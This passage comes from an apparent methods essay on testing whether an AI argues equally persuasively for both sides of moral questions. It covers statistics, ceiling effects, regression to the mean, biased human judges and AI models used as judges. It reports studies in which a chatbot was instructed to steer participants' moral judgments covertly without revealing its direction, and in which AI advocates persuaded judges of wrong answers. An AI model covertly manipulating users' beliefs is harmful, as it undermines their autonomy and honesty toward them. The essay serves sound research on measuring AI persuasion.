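| 6.0 | 4.0 to 8.0 | 3.6 to 8.4 | There is an asymmetry large enough to matter |
| 1.5 | −2.6 to 5.6 | −3.4 to 6.4 | The test is inconclusive |

More data can turn an inconclusive result into a clear one even if the estimate stays the same. Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example in which two groups differ by 0.32 points in mood and the margin is 0.5. With 15 people per group, the 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so the result is inconclusive. With 200 per group and the same averages, the interval runs from −0.498 to −0.142, which is just inside the margin.

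For an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true asymmetry is zero, Lakens's formula, adapted to A, is

n = 6s² × (2.93/m)²

where m is the margin. With s = 20, a margin of 3 points takes about 2,300 people per arm and a margin of 2 takes about 5,100.

The margin is the hardest part to choose. When there is no theory to guide the choice, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to detect. That would be too lenient here. With 200 people per arm, the margin would be about 10 points, so an AI that moved people 8 points on one side and not at all on the other could count as symmetric. It is better to set the margin well below the expected persuasive effects and to recruit enough people to test it. Costello and colleagues also set equivalence bounds in their conspiracy experiments.

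The average asymmetry can also be close to zero even when the asymmetry differs greatly between questions, so researchers should report how much it varies as well as its average.

### Separating reasons from recommendations

An AI that argues for a claim also tells people which answer to accept. Some people may move towards that answer just because the AI recommended it. If they defer to the AI more readily on one side, the test will show an asymmetry that the arguments didn't cause.

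Landes and colleagues tested this in their third experiment with 663 people. Each person rated a dilemma, asked an AI called AdviceAI for help with problems of their own choosing, and then read its advice on the dilemma before rating it again. AdviceAI was really GPT-4o, and the researchers had prepared the advice on the dilemma beforehand. It always recommended the selfish option, but the justification depended on the group:

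- *Good reasons.* For the laptop, the advice mentioned the fair market price and what the seller could do with an extra $100.
- *No reasons.* The advice recommended the online sale and then neutrally restated the dilemma, which made it about as long as the other versions.
- *Absurd reasons.* The advice claimed that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

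After advice with no reasons, people moved 6.9 points towards the selfish option. After good reasons, they moved about 10 points towards it, based on the published averages, but this was not significantly more than after no reasons. After absurd reasons, they moved 6.9 points away from the selfish option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to an AI's moral recommendation as long as its justification seems good enough. They note that Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl independently found that adding a short justification to ChatGPT's advice on another moral dilemma did not change how persuasive it was.

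The experiment is good evidence that a bare recommendation can persuade, but much weaker evidence that good reasons add nothing. Good reasons appear to have added about 3 points, and the published statistics imply a margin of error of about 4. The true addition could be from slightly below zero to 7 points, and 7 points would double the effect of the recommendation. Landes and colleagues report no equivalence test for this comparison. A test of whether the difference was within 3 points would have needed about 920 people per group, and they had about 220. They also used only two dilemmas, both chosen because advice had changed people's answers to them in the first experiment.

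Their second experiment gives firmer evidence about whether the AI's reputation causes deference. Before advising people on the dilemma, AdviceAI had answered their questions either sensibly or uselessly, for instance by recommending interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. People rated the useless version far lower. Yet altruistic and selfish advice moved answers about 29 points apart when it came from the useless version, compared with 24 from the sensible one. The margin of error on this 5-point difference is about 10 points, so a bad reputation can't have reduced the 24-point gap by much more than 5.

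A both-sides test can measure deference by adding two arms in which the AI recommends an answer without giving reasons, one for each side. The asymmetry that comes from the reasons is then

R = (change in pro arm) + (change in con arm) − (change after pro recommendation) − (change after con recommendation)

Suppose the pro and con arms change by +9 and −4 as before, and the recommendations alone produce +4 and −1. Then R = 9 − 4 − 4 + 1 = 2, so 2 of the 3 points of asymmetry came from the reasons and 1 came from greater deference to the pro recommendation. Drift affects all four arms equally, so it cancels out. The variance of R is 4s²/n, so detecting 3 points takes about 1,400 people in each of the four arms.

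Researchers shouldn't use absurd reasons as the comparison. In the third experiment, good reasons did about 17 points better than absurd ones but only about 3 points better than no reasons, so most of the 17 points came from absurd reasons doing worse than no reasons. An arm with absurd reasons is more useful as a check that people are reading the advice.

The recommendation arms work best with written messages. In a live conversation, people will ask the AI why it holds its view, and an AI that keeps refusing to answer will seem evasive. A recommendation may also prompt people to think of their own reasons. The comparison would then count some of the effect of those reasons as deference, so R is best read as the effect of the reasons the AI supplied.

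## Prior attitudes and ceiling effects

The equation in the last section gives each argument the same average effect wherever people start, which can't be right when one side has far more room to move. In the test about meat, people in the pro arm have 75 points of room on average, compared with 25 in the con arm.

Suppose the AI is equally skilled on both sides, meaning either case closes 20% of the distance between a person's view and the end of the scale. Ratings rise by 0.2 × 75 = 15 points in the pro arm and fall by 0.2 × 25 = 5 points in the con arm. The estimator A then gives an asymmetry of 10 points in favour of the claim, even though neither case was better. Reversing the wording doesn't remove the asymmetry. If people rate "eating these animals is permissible" instead, they start near 75, and the less popular answer still has three times as much room to gain.

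A *floor effect* is a cruder form of the same problem. Someone who already rates the claim 0 may become even surer that it is false but cannot report the change. Researchers call this a *ceiling effect* when it happens at the top of the scale.

Researchers can't tell how serious the problem is from the average starting view alone. Suppose each case would move everyone by 10 points if the scale had no ends. If everyone starts at 25, the measured asymmetry is zero. If half of people start at 0, a quarter at 20 and a quarter at 80, the average is still 25, but half of the con arm is already at the bottom of the scale and can't move down. The pro arm rises by 10 points and the con arm falls by an average of only 5, which gives a measured asymmetry of 5.

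### Equal persuasion depends on the scale

Persuasion might also work by shifting everyone's *log-odds* by the same amount. If someone gives a claim a 25% chance of being true, the odds are one to three, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 1/3, or about −1.1. Adding 0.5 raises the chance to about 35.5%, and subtracting 0.5 lowers it to about 16.8%. If agreement ratings behaved this way, they would rise by 10.5 points in the pro arm and fall by 8.2 in the con arm, an asymmetry of 2.3 points.

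An AI that is equally persuasive for both sides could therefore produce an asymmetry of 0, 2.3 or 10 points, depending on whether persuasiveness is measured by the number of points, the change in log-odds or the share of the remaining distance.

The choice of scale can reverse a result. In the first worked example about meat, the control arm ended at 27, the pro arm at 37 and the con arm at 19. The next table compares the two cases on each scale, treating everyone as if they were at their arm's average.

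| Scale | Pro effect | Con effect | More persuasive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 10 | 8 | Pro |
| Share of the remaining distance | 14% | 30% | Con |
| Log-odds | 0.46 | 0.46 | Neither |

"Equal persuasion" has no meaning until researchers choose a scale, and the right scale depends on what they want to know. Points suit a question about public opinion because they measure the change in the average view, which would move 2 points towards the claim if everyone heard both cases and the effects added up. The share of the remaining distance suits a question about how easily each case persuades people who start far from its position.

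Log-odds are suited to measuring how strong the reasons are. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, a piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the starting probability. Two equally strong arguments for opposite answers should therefore shift an ideal reasoner's log-odds by equal amounts. Of the three, this is the closest to what a both-sides test is meant to measure, but it only makes sense if people rate how likely the claim is to be true, rather than how far they agree with it.

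Log-odds are also infinite at the ends of the scale, so researchers have to replace a rating of 0 with some small number, and their choice greatly affects the measured shift. If they use 1, a move from 0 to 5 counts as a shift of 1.7. If they use 0.1, the same move counts as a shift of 4.0, eight times the shift of 0.5 in the example above.

Researchers can sensibly keep points as the primary scale, since they need no such adjustment, and report the other two scales beside them. They should name all three in advance, along with the replacement for ratings of 0 and 100. They can be most confident in the result when the same side wins on every scale. In the worked example, the con case closed 30% of its remaining distance, so the pro case would have to move people by about 22 points to match it. If it moved them further than that, unequal room would be unlikely to explain its lead.

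### Vote swings in public debates

The problem arises in public debates. Intelligence Squared US, now called Open to Debate, has its audience vote for, against or undecided before and after each debate. The side with the bigger shift in its direction wins (Open to Debate, *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, 2022).

Counting only the final votes would favor whichever side was popular to begin with. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) used 108 of these debates in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* to study how speakers respond to one another, partly because they thought the scoring separated the result from the audience's prior leaning. Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) used the winners of 118 debates in *Winning on the Merits* to train a model that infers which topics give each side strong arguments. If unpopular positions win more often just because they have more votes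 to gain, the model's estimates of argument strength could partly reflect unpopularity.

Several analyses suggest that starting behind helps. The economist Robin Hanson reports in *Why Refuse To Debate*, on Overcoming Bias, that the less popular side almost always gained a lot in the series' first 27 debates. A later Open to Debate analysis of 119 debates found that unpopular positions tended to gain support and popular ones to lose it. The pattern was strongest in debates on science and technology and much weaker in those on politics and economics.

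Part of this pattern comes from undecided voters. The analysis of 119 debates measured each side's share of decided voters. Suppose 60% of an audience starts in favour, 10% against and 30% undecided, and the undecided voters split evenly after the debate. Both sides gain 15 percentage points, so the official scoring gives a tie. But the popular side's share of decided voters falls from 86% to 75%, even though it lost none of its supporters. A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias raised a similar objection to Hanson's charts.

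*Winning a Debate*, an analysis of 88 debates, avoids this difficulty by looking at the official scores and at how voters moved between the three options. When the side supporting the motion began with at least 60% of the vote, it lost six of seven debates. Most positions began with between 20% and 50%, and these showed no obvious bias. There was also no clear trend when the opposing side began with a large lead. Supporting sides that started at 55% or more had a statistically significant disadvantage, but this finding rests on 11 debates and a threshold chosen after looking at the data.

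A side can lose a debate despite converting people at a higher rate, as happened in one about whether safe spaces are dangerous. Before the debate, 57% of the audience supported the motion, 25% opposed it and 18% were undecided. The side in favour converted 44% of opponents and 39% of undecided voters, while the side against converted 26% of supporters and 33% of undecided voters. But there were more supporters to convert, so the side against gained about 15 percentage points of the audience from them, while the side in favour gained only 11 from opponents. Overall, the side in favour lost 1 point, and the side against gained 10 and won.

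In six of the 88 debates, the official winner was not the side with the higher conversion rates. In all six, the official winner had started with less support. But conversion rates also appear to be biased, since sides that began with at least half the vote nearly always won by that measure.

Another reader of Overcoming Bias defended the official scoring by asking why a position deserves 90% support if its arguments can't convince nine people for every one the other side convinces. For support to stay at 90%, opponents would have to switch sides at nine times the rate of supporters. Scoring by points applies this demanding standard to every popular view. That may be fair if views become popular because of good reasons, but a both-sides test can't assume they do. Scoring by conversion rates has the opposite drawback. *Winning a Debate* points out that a long series of debates that were even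 by this measure would push any audience towards a 50/50 split.

In Bet On It's *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results*, the economist Bryan Caplan goes further and argues that someone who defends a position with no initial support cannot lose under the official scoring. This is strictly true only if nobody starts undecided, because the other side could win over undecided voters. Caplan also quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who doubts that 30% of an audience could be truly undecided about whether paying for sex is wrong. If many of those voters already leaned one way, some of the recorded swing came from people admitting a view they already held.

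The analyses all draw on the same series and overlap heavily, so they count as one body of evidence. It suggests that positions that start very popular are at a disadvantage, at least when their side is defending the motion, but it has little bearing on positions that start nearer the middle.

### Starting views in conversations with AI

Experiments with AI persuaders show a similar dependence on starting views. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert persuaders and tested whether 14 characteristics of the participants affected the AI's lead. Prior attitude mattered most. Among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, the AI moved views 8.7 points further than human persuaders did. At the 75th percentile, its lead was 3.7 points.

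Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who already agreed may have had less room to change. This is plausible because if the two percentiles were at ratings of 30 and 70, people at the higher one could move up only 30 points, compared with 70 at the lower one. A lead that shrank in proportion would fall from 8.7 points to 3.7, as the AI's lead did. Another possible explanation is that people who already agreed had heard more of the arguments. The only other characteristic that clearly affected the AI's lead was knowledge of the issue. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among people who knew more.

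In that experiment, the AI and the human persuaders argued for the same conclusion, so they had the same room to shift the audience's views. Even so, the AI's lead was less than half as large in one part of the audience as in another. In a both-sides test, the two arms argue for opposite conclusions, so a participant who already strongly favors one conclusion has little room to move toward it and a lot of room to move toward the other. The audience's starting views could therefore affect the asymmetry between the arms even more than they affected the AI's lead.

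### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean also causes a problem when researchers select people by their first ratings. Suppose 300 people rate a claim. A hundred have a settled view of 20, a hundred of 30 and a hundred of 40, but each rating is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. The researchers recruit everyone whose first rating is 20 or less.

About half of these recruits have a view of 20 but gave a rating of 10, and the other half have a view of 30 but gave a rating of 20. Their first ratings average 15 but their views average 25, so their second ratings will average about 25, a rise of about 10 points, even though they have heard no argument.

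The control arm removes this error if the researchers assign recruits to arms at random. It doesn't if people with low first ratings hear the case for a higher rating and people with high first ratings hear the case for a lower one. Each group then drifts towards the average, which is also the direction its case argues for, so both cases look more persuasive than they are. If one group starts further from the average, it also drifts further, which creates a false asymmetry between the two cases.

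### When the first rating decides the side

In their brief-chatbot study, Teng and colleagues chose the chatbot's side based on each participant's first rating on a nine-point scale. The chatbot argued for strictness after a rating below 5 and for leniency after one above 5. The researchers recruited participants at the University of Hong Kong, and each conversation lasted five minutes. In the control condition, people rated a wrongful act before and after chatting about a neutral subject, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

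The researchers told the chatbot to argue for leniency by bringing up mitigating factors, such as the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure of the situation and whether the harm was reversible. To argue for strictness, it was to bring up foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and neglected alternatives. They also told it never to reveal which way it was steering the conversation.

The researchers tried to leave room for ratings to move in either direction by choosing acts that 42 people in a pilot had rated between 4.57 and 4.90 on average. But the participants' first ratings were stricter, averaging about 6.1. All 47 people who returned for the follow-up had therefore heard at least one argument for leniency, while only 26 had heard one for strictness.

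Scores rose by 1.25 points after arguments for strictness and fell by 0.39 after arguments for leniency. Two weeks later, the rise was 1.48 points and the fall was 0.53. Changes in how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved were smaller and less consistent. Participants rated the persuading and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants didn't notice the influence.

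The chatbot moved people further when it argued for strictness than when it argued for leniency, and unequal room to move can't explain the difference. Because it always argued towards the far side of the scale, it had 5.8 points of room when arguing for strictness and 6.5 when arguing for leniency. It closed about 22% of that distance for strictness and 6% for leniency. But the people who heard the case for strictness had started 2.9 points below the average first rating, while those who heard the case for leniency had started only 1.4 points above it. Regression to the mean would therefore have added about twice as much to the apparent effect of arguing for strictness as to that of arguing for leniency.

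The average rating in the control condition was 5.40 both before and after the conversation. This rules out a general drift in one direction but not regression to the mean, because low ratings that rise and high ratings that fall cancel out in the average.

The study's overall measure of persuasion has the same weakness. Teng and colleagues divided each change by the person's first rating. In the persuasion condition they counted any movement in the intended direction as positive, so regression to the mean would have raised the score whichever side people heard. In the control condition they counted rises as positive and falls as negative, so regression would have largely cancelled out. The measure also gives different scores to equal movements. A rise from 3 to 4 counts as 33% and a fall from 7 to 6 as 14%, although both are one point out of a possible six.

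A further analysis in the supplement deals with the problem better. Teng and colleagues split the control ratings by whether they started above or below 5, and compared each group with the matching persuasion group. Neither control group changed significantly during the session, and both persuasion groups moved significantly more than their controls. This is reasonable evidence that the chatbot had an immediate effect in each direction, though the effect toward leniency was only just significant (p = 0.045).

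The split gives less support to the claim that the effects lasted. Control ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly between the end of the session and the follow-up, while the ratings of people who had heard arguments for leniency stayed about the same. The effect is the difference between these two groups, so it shrank when the control ratings fell, although Teng and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that persuasion persisted. The supplement doesn't give the size of the fall, so readers can't calculate how much of the effect remained.

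A control condition can't make the effects of arguing for strictness and leniency comparable, because the chatbot argued only for strictness when the first rating was below 5 and only for leniency when it was above 5. The larger effect for strictness could come from stronger arguments, from people with low ratings being easier to move, or from the particular acts they had rated low. The chatbot chose its side at random only after a first rating of exactly 5, which left equal room to move in either direction. Those conversations amount to a small both-sides test, but Teng and colleagues don't report them separately. Choosing the side at random after every first rating would have made the whole study a both-sides test.

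### Giving both sides equal room

The most direct remedy is to recruit people who start near 50. Both sides then have equal room to move them, and equal skill gives an asymmetry of zero on any scale that treats the two ends alike. Starting from 50, closing 20% of the distance to either end moves people 10 points, and a shift of 0.5 in log-odds in either direction moves them 12.2 points. The choice of scale can still affect the size of a real asymmetry.

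Such people are scarce when the claim is unpopular. If starting views roughly follow a bell curve around 25 with a standard deviation of 20, about 19% of people fall between 40 and 60. To fill three arms of 2,100 each, researchers would have to screen about 34,000 people. Some who answer 50 are torn between the two sides, while others don't care or, as Tabarrok suspects of debate audiences, would rather not say. Screening also causes regression to the mean. With the earlier correlation of 0.8 between first and second ratings, people who rate the claim 50 at screening will average 45 the next time. Researchers should therefore take a fresh rating before the conversation and use that as the baseline.

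Researchers could instead match people with equal room to move, for example by having the AI argue for the claim to people who start at 25 and against it to people who start at 75. This repeats the main flaw of the brief-chatbot study, because the effect of the side argued can't be separated from the effect of prior attitude. It also adds a large error from regression to the mean. With the same figure of 0.8 and an overall average of 25, people at 25 would stay there on average, while people at 75 would fall by 10 points without hearing an argument. Separate control groups at each level would remove this 10-point error, but the two sides would still be tested on different kinds of people.

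Reweighting is better because it keeps the random assignment. The researchers test everyone, then give more weight to people with uncommon starting views until the starting ratings in each arm are balanced around 50. Suppose eleven people in twelve start at 20 and the twelfth starts at 80. The average is 25, and counting each group as half brings it to 50. If each case moves people 20% of the way to its end of the scale, the weighted effect is 10 points in both arms and the false asymmetry disappears.

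Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. In an arm of 1,000 people, half of the weighted result would depend on the 83 who started at 80, and the estimate would be about as precise as one from 300 people. Reweighting also balances supporters and opponents only by number, and assumes that the two groups are otherwise equally open to persuasion. Those 83 might be unusual in other ways. Many could be vegetarians, for example, who would already have heard every argument against eating meat and have a way of life to defend.

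A *Tobit model* is the usual statistical model for ratings cut off at the end of the scale. It treats a rating of 0 as "0 or lower" and estimates movement in an underlying attitude that has no limit. Suppose underlying attitudes follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 20, and the pro case raises them by 10 points while the con case lowers them by 10. About 11% of people would start with a rating of 0. Average ratings would rise by 9.3 points in the pro arm and fall by 8.4 in the con arm. The model would correct this 0.9-point difference, which comes only from the cutoff.

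But someone who answers 0 may mean exactly 0, in which case the model estimates movement that never happened. The data also don't directly show any change in people who start at 0 and stay there, so the model estimates it from the assumed bell curve. The model corrects only for the cut-off, so its results will still show an asymmetry if persuasion becomes harder as people approach the end of the scale, as it does when each case closes 20% of the remaining distance.

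Better scales can prevent some of these problems. Someone who rates a claim 2 on a nine-point scale can go down by only one step, while a 0–100 scale leaves room for smaller changes. Averaging several ratings of the same claim doesn't help if someone answers 0 to all of them. Researchers also need milder claims to give that person room, such as "it would be slightly better not to eat these animals". But the AI may have argued for a stronger claim than the one people are rating, and a person can accept the mild version without accepting the reason for it.

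Researchers should always report the asymmetry at each starting level. The next table shows the results that an AI equally persuasive for both sides would produce on two of the scales.

| Starting rating | Asymmetry if each case closes 20% of the distance | Asymmetry if each case shifts log-odds by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | −8 | −2.0 |
| 90 | −16 | −1.8 |

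In both columns the asymmetry changes sign at 50. If a test produces the same pattern, the cause is probably unequal room to move, even if the overall average asymmetry is large. If the pro case still leads among people who start at 50, and none of the other biases is masking an equal lead for the con case there, then unequal room to move didn't cause the pro case's lead.

Researchers can estimate the asymmetry at 50 even when few people start there, by letting the effects p and c in the earlier equation vary with the first rating and then calculating p + c for someone who starts at 50. If starting ratings average 25 with a standard deviation of 20, this takes roughly 5,400 people per arm, about 2.6 times the 2,100 needed to estimate the overall average. It also assumes that the effects change linearly between 25 and 50. A plot of the results at each starting level will show whether that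 is reasonable, provided the sample includes enough people near the middle.

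## Judges who reward the side they already favour

Asking judges which side argued better avoids the problem that one side may have less room to move them on a rating scale. But a judge can answer by naming the side they agreed with before reading anything.

Suppose 80% of judges think it is permissible to eat animals raised without suffering, and the other 20% think it is wrong. Each judge reads both cases and picks their own side 85% of the time, whatever the AI wrote. The share of contests that "permissible" wins is then

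0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.71

A researcher who didn't know the judges' views would see one case beat the other by 71% to 29% and might conclude that its arguments were better. Recruiting more judges of the same kind would only make that mistaken conclusion look more certain.

The same skewed opinion has the opposite effect on attitude change. People who think eating these animals is permissible have more room to move towards "wrong" than away from it. In the earlier example where each case closed 20% of the remaining distance, this gave "wrong" a false 10-point advantage. So when one population hears two equally good cases, the minority view can win on attitude change while the majority view wins on verdicts.

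If a test produces this pattern, researchers should suspect the judges' starting opinions before they look for a cause in the arguments. If one side wins on both measures, the result is more credible, because one of them was probably biased against that side. Unequal effort by the AI could still explain the result, though.

### Biased ratings, ordinary persuasion

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) is the classic evidence that people rate arguments more highly when they support the side they already favour. The researchers gave two invented studies to 48 Stanford students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. One study found that the death penalty deters murder, and the other found that it doesn't. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so that neither finding had the better method overall. The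 students rated how convincing each study was on a scale from −8 to 8.

On average, supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.2 points higher than the other study, and opponents rated it 2.2 points lower. The next table shows which study would have won with different panels, based on these averages.

| Panel | Study finding deterrence | Study finding none | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All supporters | 1.4 | −1.8 | Deterrence, by 3.2 |
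| 80% supporters | 0.7 | −1.4 | Deterrence, by 2.1 |
| Half and half | −0.35 | −0.85 | Deterrence, by 0.5 |
| 80% opponents | −1.4 | −0.3 | No deterrence, by 1.1 |
| All opponents | −2.1 | 0.1 | No deterrence, by 2.2 |

*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments that help to explain why judges give higher ratings to the side they already favour. People spent longer examining arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, looked harder for ways to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result. A judge who eats meat may read the case for eating meat once and accept it, then search the opposing case for flaws.

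Judges who reward the side they already favour aren't necessarily irrational. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that people who evaluate evidence without bias can still disagree more after seeing the same evidence. Someone with good grounds for a moral view can reasonably suspect that a clever argument against it contains a mistake they haven't spotted yet. But even a reasonable judge distorts the measurement, because the verdict reflects reasons the judge already had as well as those the AI gave.

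Lord and colleagues also reported that the students' attitudes became more extreme after they read both studies. If arguments regularly made opponents more opposed, a both-sides test would be very hard to interpret. Later research supports this finding much less than the first.

One objection is that the researchers asked students how much their views had shifted instead of comparing ratings taken before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarisation on capital punishment when people reported their own change, and a substantial bias in how they weighed essays on two controversial issues. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that genuine polarisation happens after people see mixed evidence, but infrequently.

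Another objection is that every student in 1979 read both studies, so there was no comparison group. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) ran three experiments that randomly assigned people to receive different information. They estimated the effects separately for people who started on each side, and found no group whose average view moved away from the information.

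Guess and Coppock's experiment on the death penalty had 686 participants. According to *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which corrects some of the published figures, supporters who read two studies finding deterrence would end up 0.68 points more favourable on a seven-point scale than supporters who read two studies finding none. For opponents, the difference was 0.23 points in the same direction, and neither kind of study had a statistically significant effect on them.

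Ratings in the same experiment were still biased. 118 people read one study on each side, as the students had in 1979. On a similar scale, supporters rated the study that agreed with them 4.1 points more convincing than the other, and opponents rated theirs 2.2 points more convincing. People can therefore call an argument weak and still move towards it, which is a strong reason to use attitude change, not ratings of the arguments, as the main outcome.

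Tone may be an exception. *Confronting Core Issues* tested arguments that OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote against the political positions each participant cared about most. It found credible evidence of polarisation, but only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. An AI that defends eating meat courteously but attacks it scathingly could therefore drive away only the people who favour eating meat. Raters should compare the two cases for tone as well as effort.

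### Judges from opposed camps

Researchers have also studied this problem outside the laboratory, using votes in online debates. On the website debate.org, two people debated a question in writing and visitors voted on the winner. Voters could fill in a profile with their politics, religion and positions on issues such as abortion. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) describes a collection of 78,000 of these debates, which Esin Durmus and Claire Cardie had used to study how voters' prior beliefs and similarity to the debaters affected the result.

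*Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (2020) cites their work among studies showing that an audience's characteristics and beliefs matter. A model trained on these votes to recognise good arguments could partly learn to recognise popular opinions. But visitors chose which debates to vote on, so the votes can't show how they would have judged a random sample of debates.

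*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test. The researchers screened 650 people to find 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked these 68 judges whether specific claims about the disease were true. Each judge first recorded an answer and a confidence level. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In a *consultancy*, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random. The judges completed 448 sessions of each kind.

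The consultancy sessions show how much a judge's first answer affects an advocate's success. The next table gives the share of judges who ended up on the AI's side, calculated from the published results.

| The AI argued for | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's first answer | 90% | 81% |
| The opposite answer | 75% | 51% |

The AI's success rate rose by about 23 percentage points on average when it argued for what the judge already thought, and by about 16 when it argued for the correct answer. In a moral test, researchers don't know which answer is correct, so they can't separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. They would see only that the AI succeeded with 86% of judges who already agreed with it and 60% of those who didn't.

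Hearing both sides in a debate made judges from both camps more accurate. Mainstream judges' accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1%, and sceptics' from 62.0% to 69.0%. After consultancies, mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56%, while sceptics' rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore about 15 points for mainstream judges and about 5 points for sceptics, though the difference for sceptics was not statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may make the two camps perform more equally, but their test of that effect was also not significant (p = 0.13).

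The two camps were about equally accurate at the start, so a person's general outlook on COVID-19 was a poor guide to whether they would judge a particular claim correctly. For example, a believer in masks could easily misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The same applies to moral camps. A vegetarian may avoid meat for health reasons and see nothing wrong with killing a well-treated animal, so recruiting vegetarians doesn't guarantee judges who think such killing is wrong.

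### AI models as judges

Model judges are cheap and can read the same two cases hundreds of times, but they also favour some answers before reading any arguments. In the debates that Carro and colleagues ran between AI models, the judge usually chose the same answer to a question regardless of which model argued for it. It did so 77.7% of the time with a single advocate, 85.9% when the debaters took turns, and 84.5% when they wrote at the same time.

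If a judge decided by coin flip, more than half its verdicts on a question would still match, on average, because one answer usually comes out ahead by chance. The judge gave 8, 12 and 24 verdicts per question in the three formats, and coin flips would produce average agreement of about 64%, 61% and 58%. The judge was clearly more consistent than that, but the raw figure for a single advocate overstates its consistency.

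Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. But they didn't ask the judge for its own answers beforehand, and a judge with no opinion would also be consistent if one side of each question had better reasons. A few extra queries per question would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

Wang and Koch provide separate evidence that models resist moral positions far from their own. They recorded eight models' views of moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then showed each model an argument for a different position. The models moved 30–50% of the distance towards that position when it was one or two steps away, but only 7–24% when it was four or more steps away. In 157 trials at the longer distances, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never increased the probability it gave to the position argued for. In a both-sides test, a judge with a firm view will find one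 case close to its own position and the other far away.

A model may also be a bad judge because it changes its views too easily. In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025) asked models to rate statements, most of them political, from −10 to 10. Each model then read a debate between two copies of itself and rated the statement again. In a second set of debates, the researchers told the copy defending the model's original view to argue badly.

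| Model | Average shift after a fair debate | Average shift after its own side argued badly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Mistral Large | 1.85 | 4.79 |
| Llama 7B | 8.82 | 8.91 |

Qwen2 hardly moved even when the side it favoured argued badly, and Llama moved by almost half the scale in both conditions. Of these three models, only Mistral Large responded much to the quality of the debate. The models are old, so we can't learn much about current ones from these figures, but the check is still worth using. Before a test, researchers can deliberately weaken the pro case on some questions and the con case on others, and they should exclude any judge whose verdicts don't change.

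Model judges can also favour a case because of where it appears. The judge in Carro and colleagues' study, described in the section on effort, tended to prefer the second debater when the two took turns. If the AI has written both cases in advance, researchers can show the judge each pair in both orders and count a win only when the verdicts match. This removes the advantage of position but not the effect of the judge's opinion, so every number in the 71% example would stay the same.

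Carro and colleagues also cite research showing that models prefer their own writing. When one model writes both cases, this preference should largely cancel out, unless the model writes less like itself when it argues against its default view. The preference matters more when a second model writes one of the cases. If model A debates model B and the judge is another copy of A, the judge may favour whichever case A wrote. Having both models argue both sides means this bias helps each side equally often, and using an unrelated model as judge avoids it.

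### How closely model judges match people

Researchers may want a model to stand in for an audience and predict whether an argument would change someone's mind. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested whether models can do this on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight models judged each reply separately.

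The models were wrong on 41–46% of replies, while guessing would be wrong on 50%. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 0.178, and GPT-4o-mini scored lowest at 0.079. Agreement was no worse on posts about values than on posts about facts or policy, so the difficulty isn't specific to moral questions.

The human record is imperfect too. Some authors probably changed their minds without saying so, or only after further discussion, and a yes-or-no label can't show a partial change. These faults would lower even a good judge's scores, but they are unlikely to explain errors on more than four replies in ten.

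A model with a low kappa can still lean equally towards both sides, which might seem good enough for measuring an asymmetry. The difficulty is that its errors shrink any real difference. If a model calls a share *t* of persuasive replies persuasive, and a share *f* of unpersuasive ones, then

reported share = f + (t − f) × true share

Exactly half of the replies in the ChangeMyView pairs were persuasive, so t − f equals kappa. Suppose the pro case changes the minds of 30% of people and the con case 20%. GPT-5.5's judgments would show a difference of about 1.8 points instead of 10, and GPT-4o-mini's about 0.8. If either model also called the con case persuasive 2 points more often, regardless of its effect, it would wrongly rank the con case as more persuasive.

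The value of *f* depends heavily on how researchers frame the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged that about 80% of replies would change the post author's view when it was told to answer as the author, but about 20% when it was asked to predict the author's reaction as an observer. All eight models judged fewer replies persuasive as observers.

Models and people also respond to somewhat different features. Replies whose wording differed more from the original post were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade models. This could bias a moral test against the unpopular side, whose arguments may be less familiar. For example, people might find an argument about animals' plans for the future refreshing, while a model judge might give it a lower score for straying from the question.

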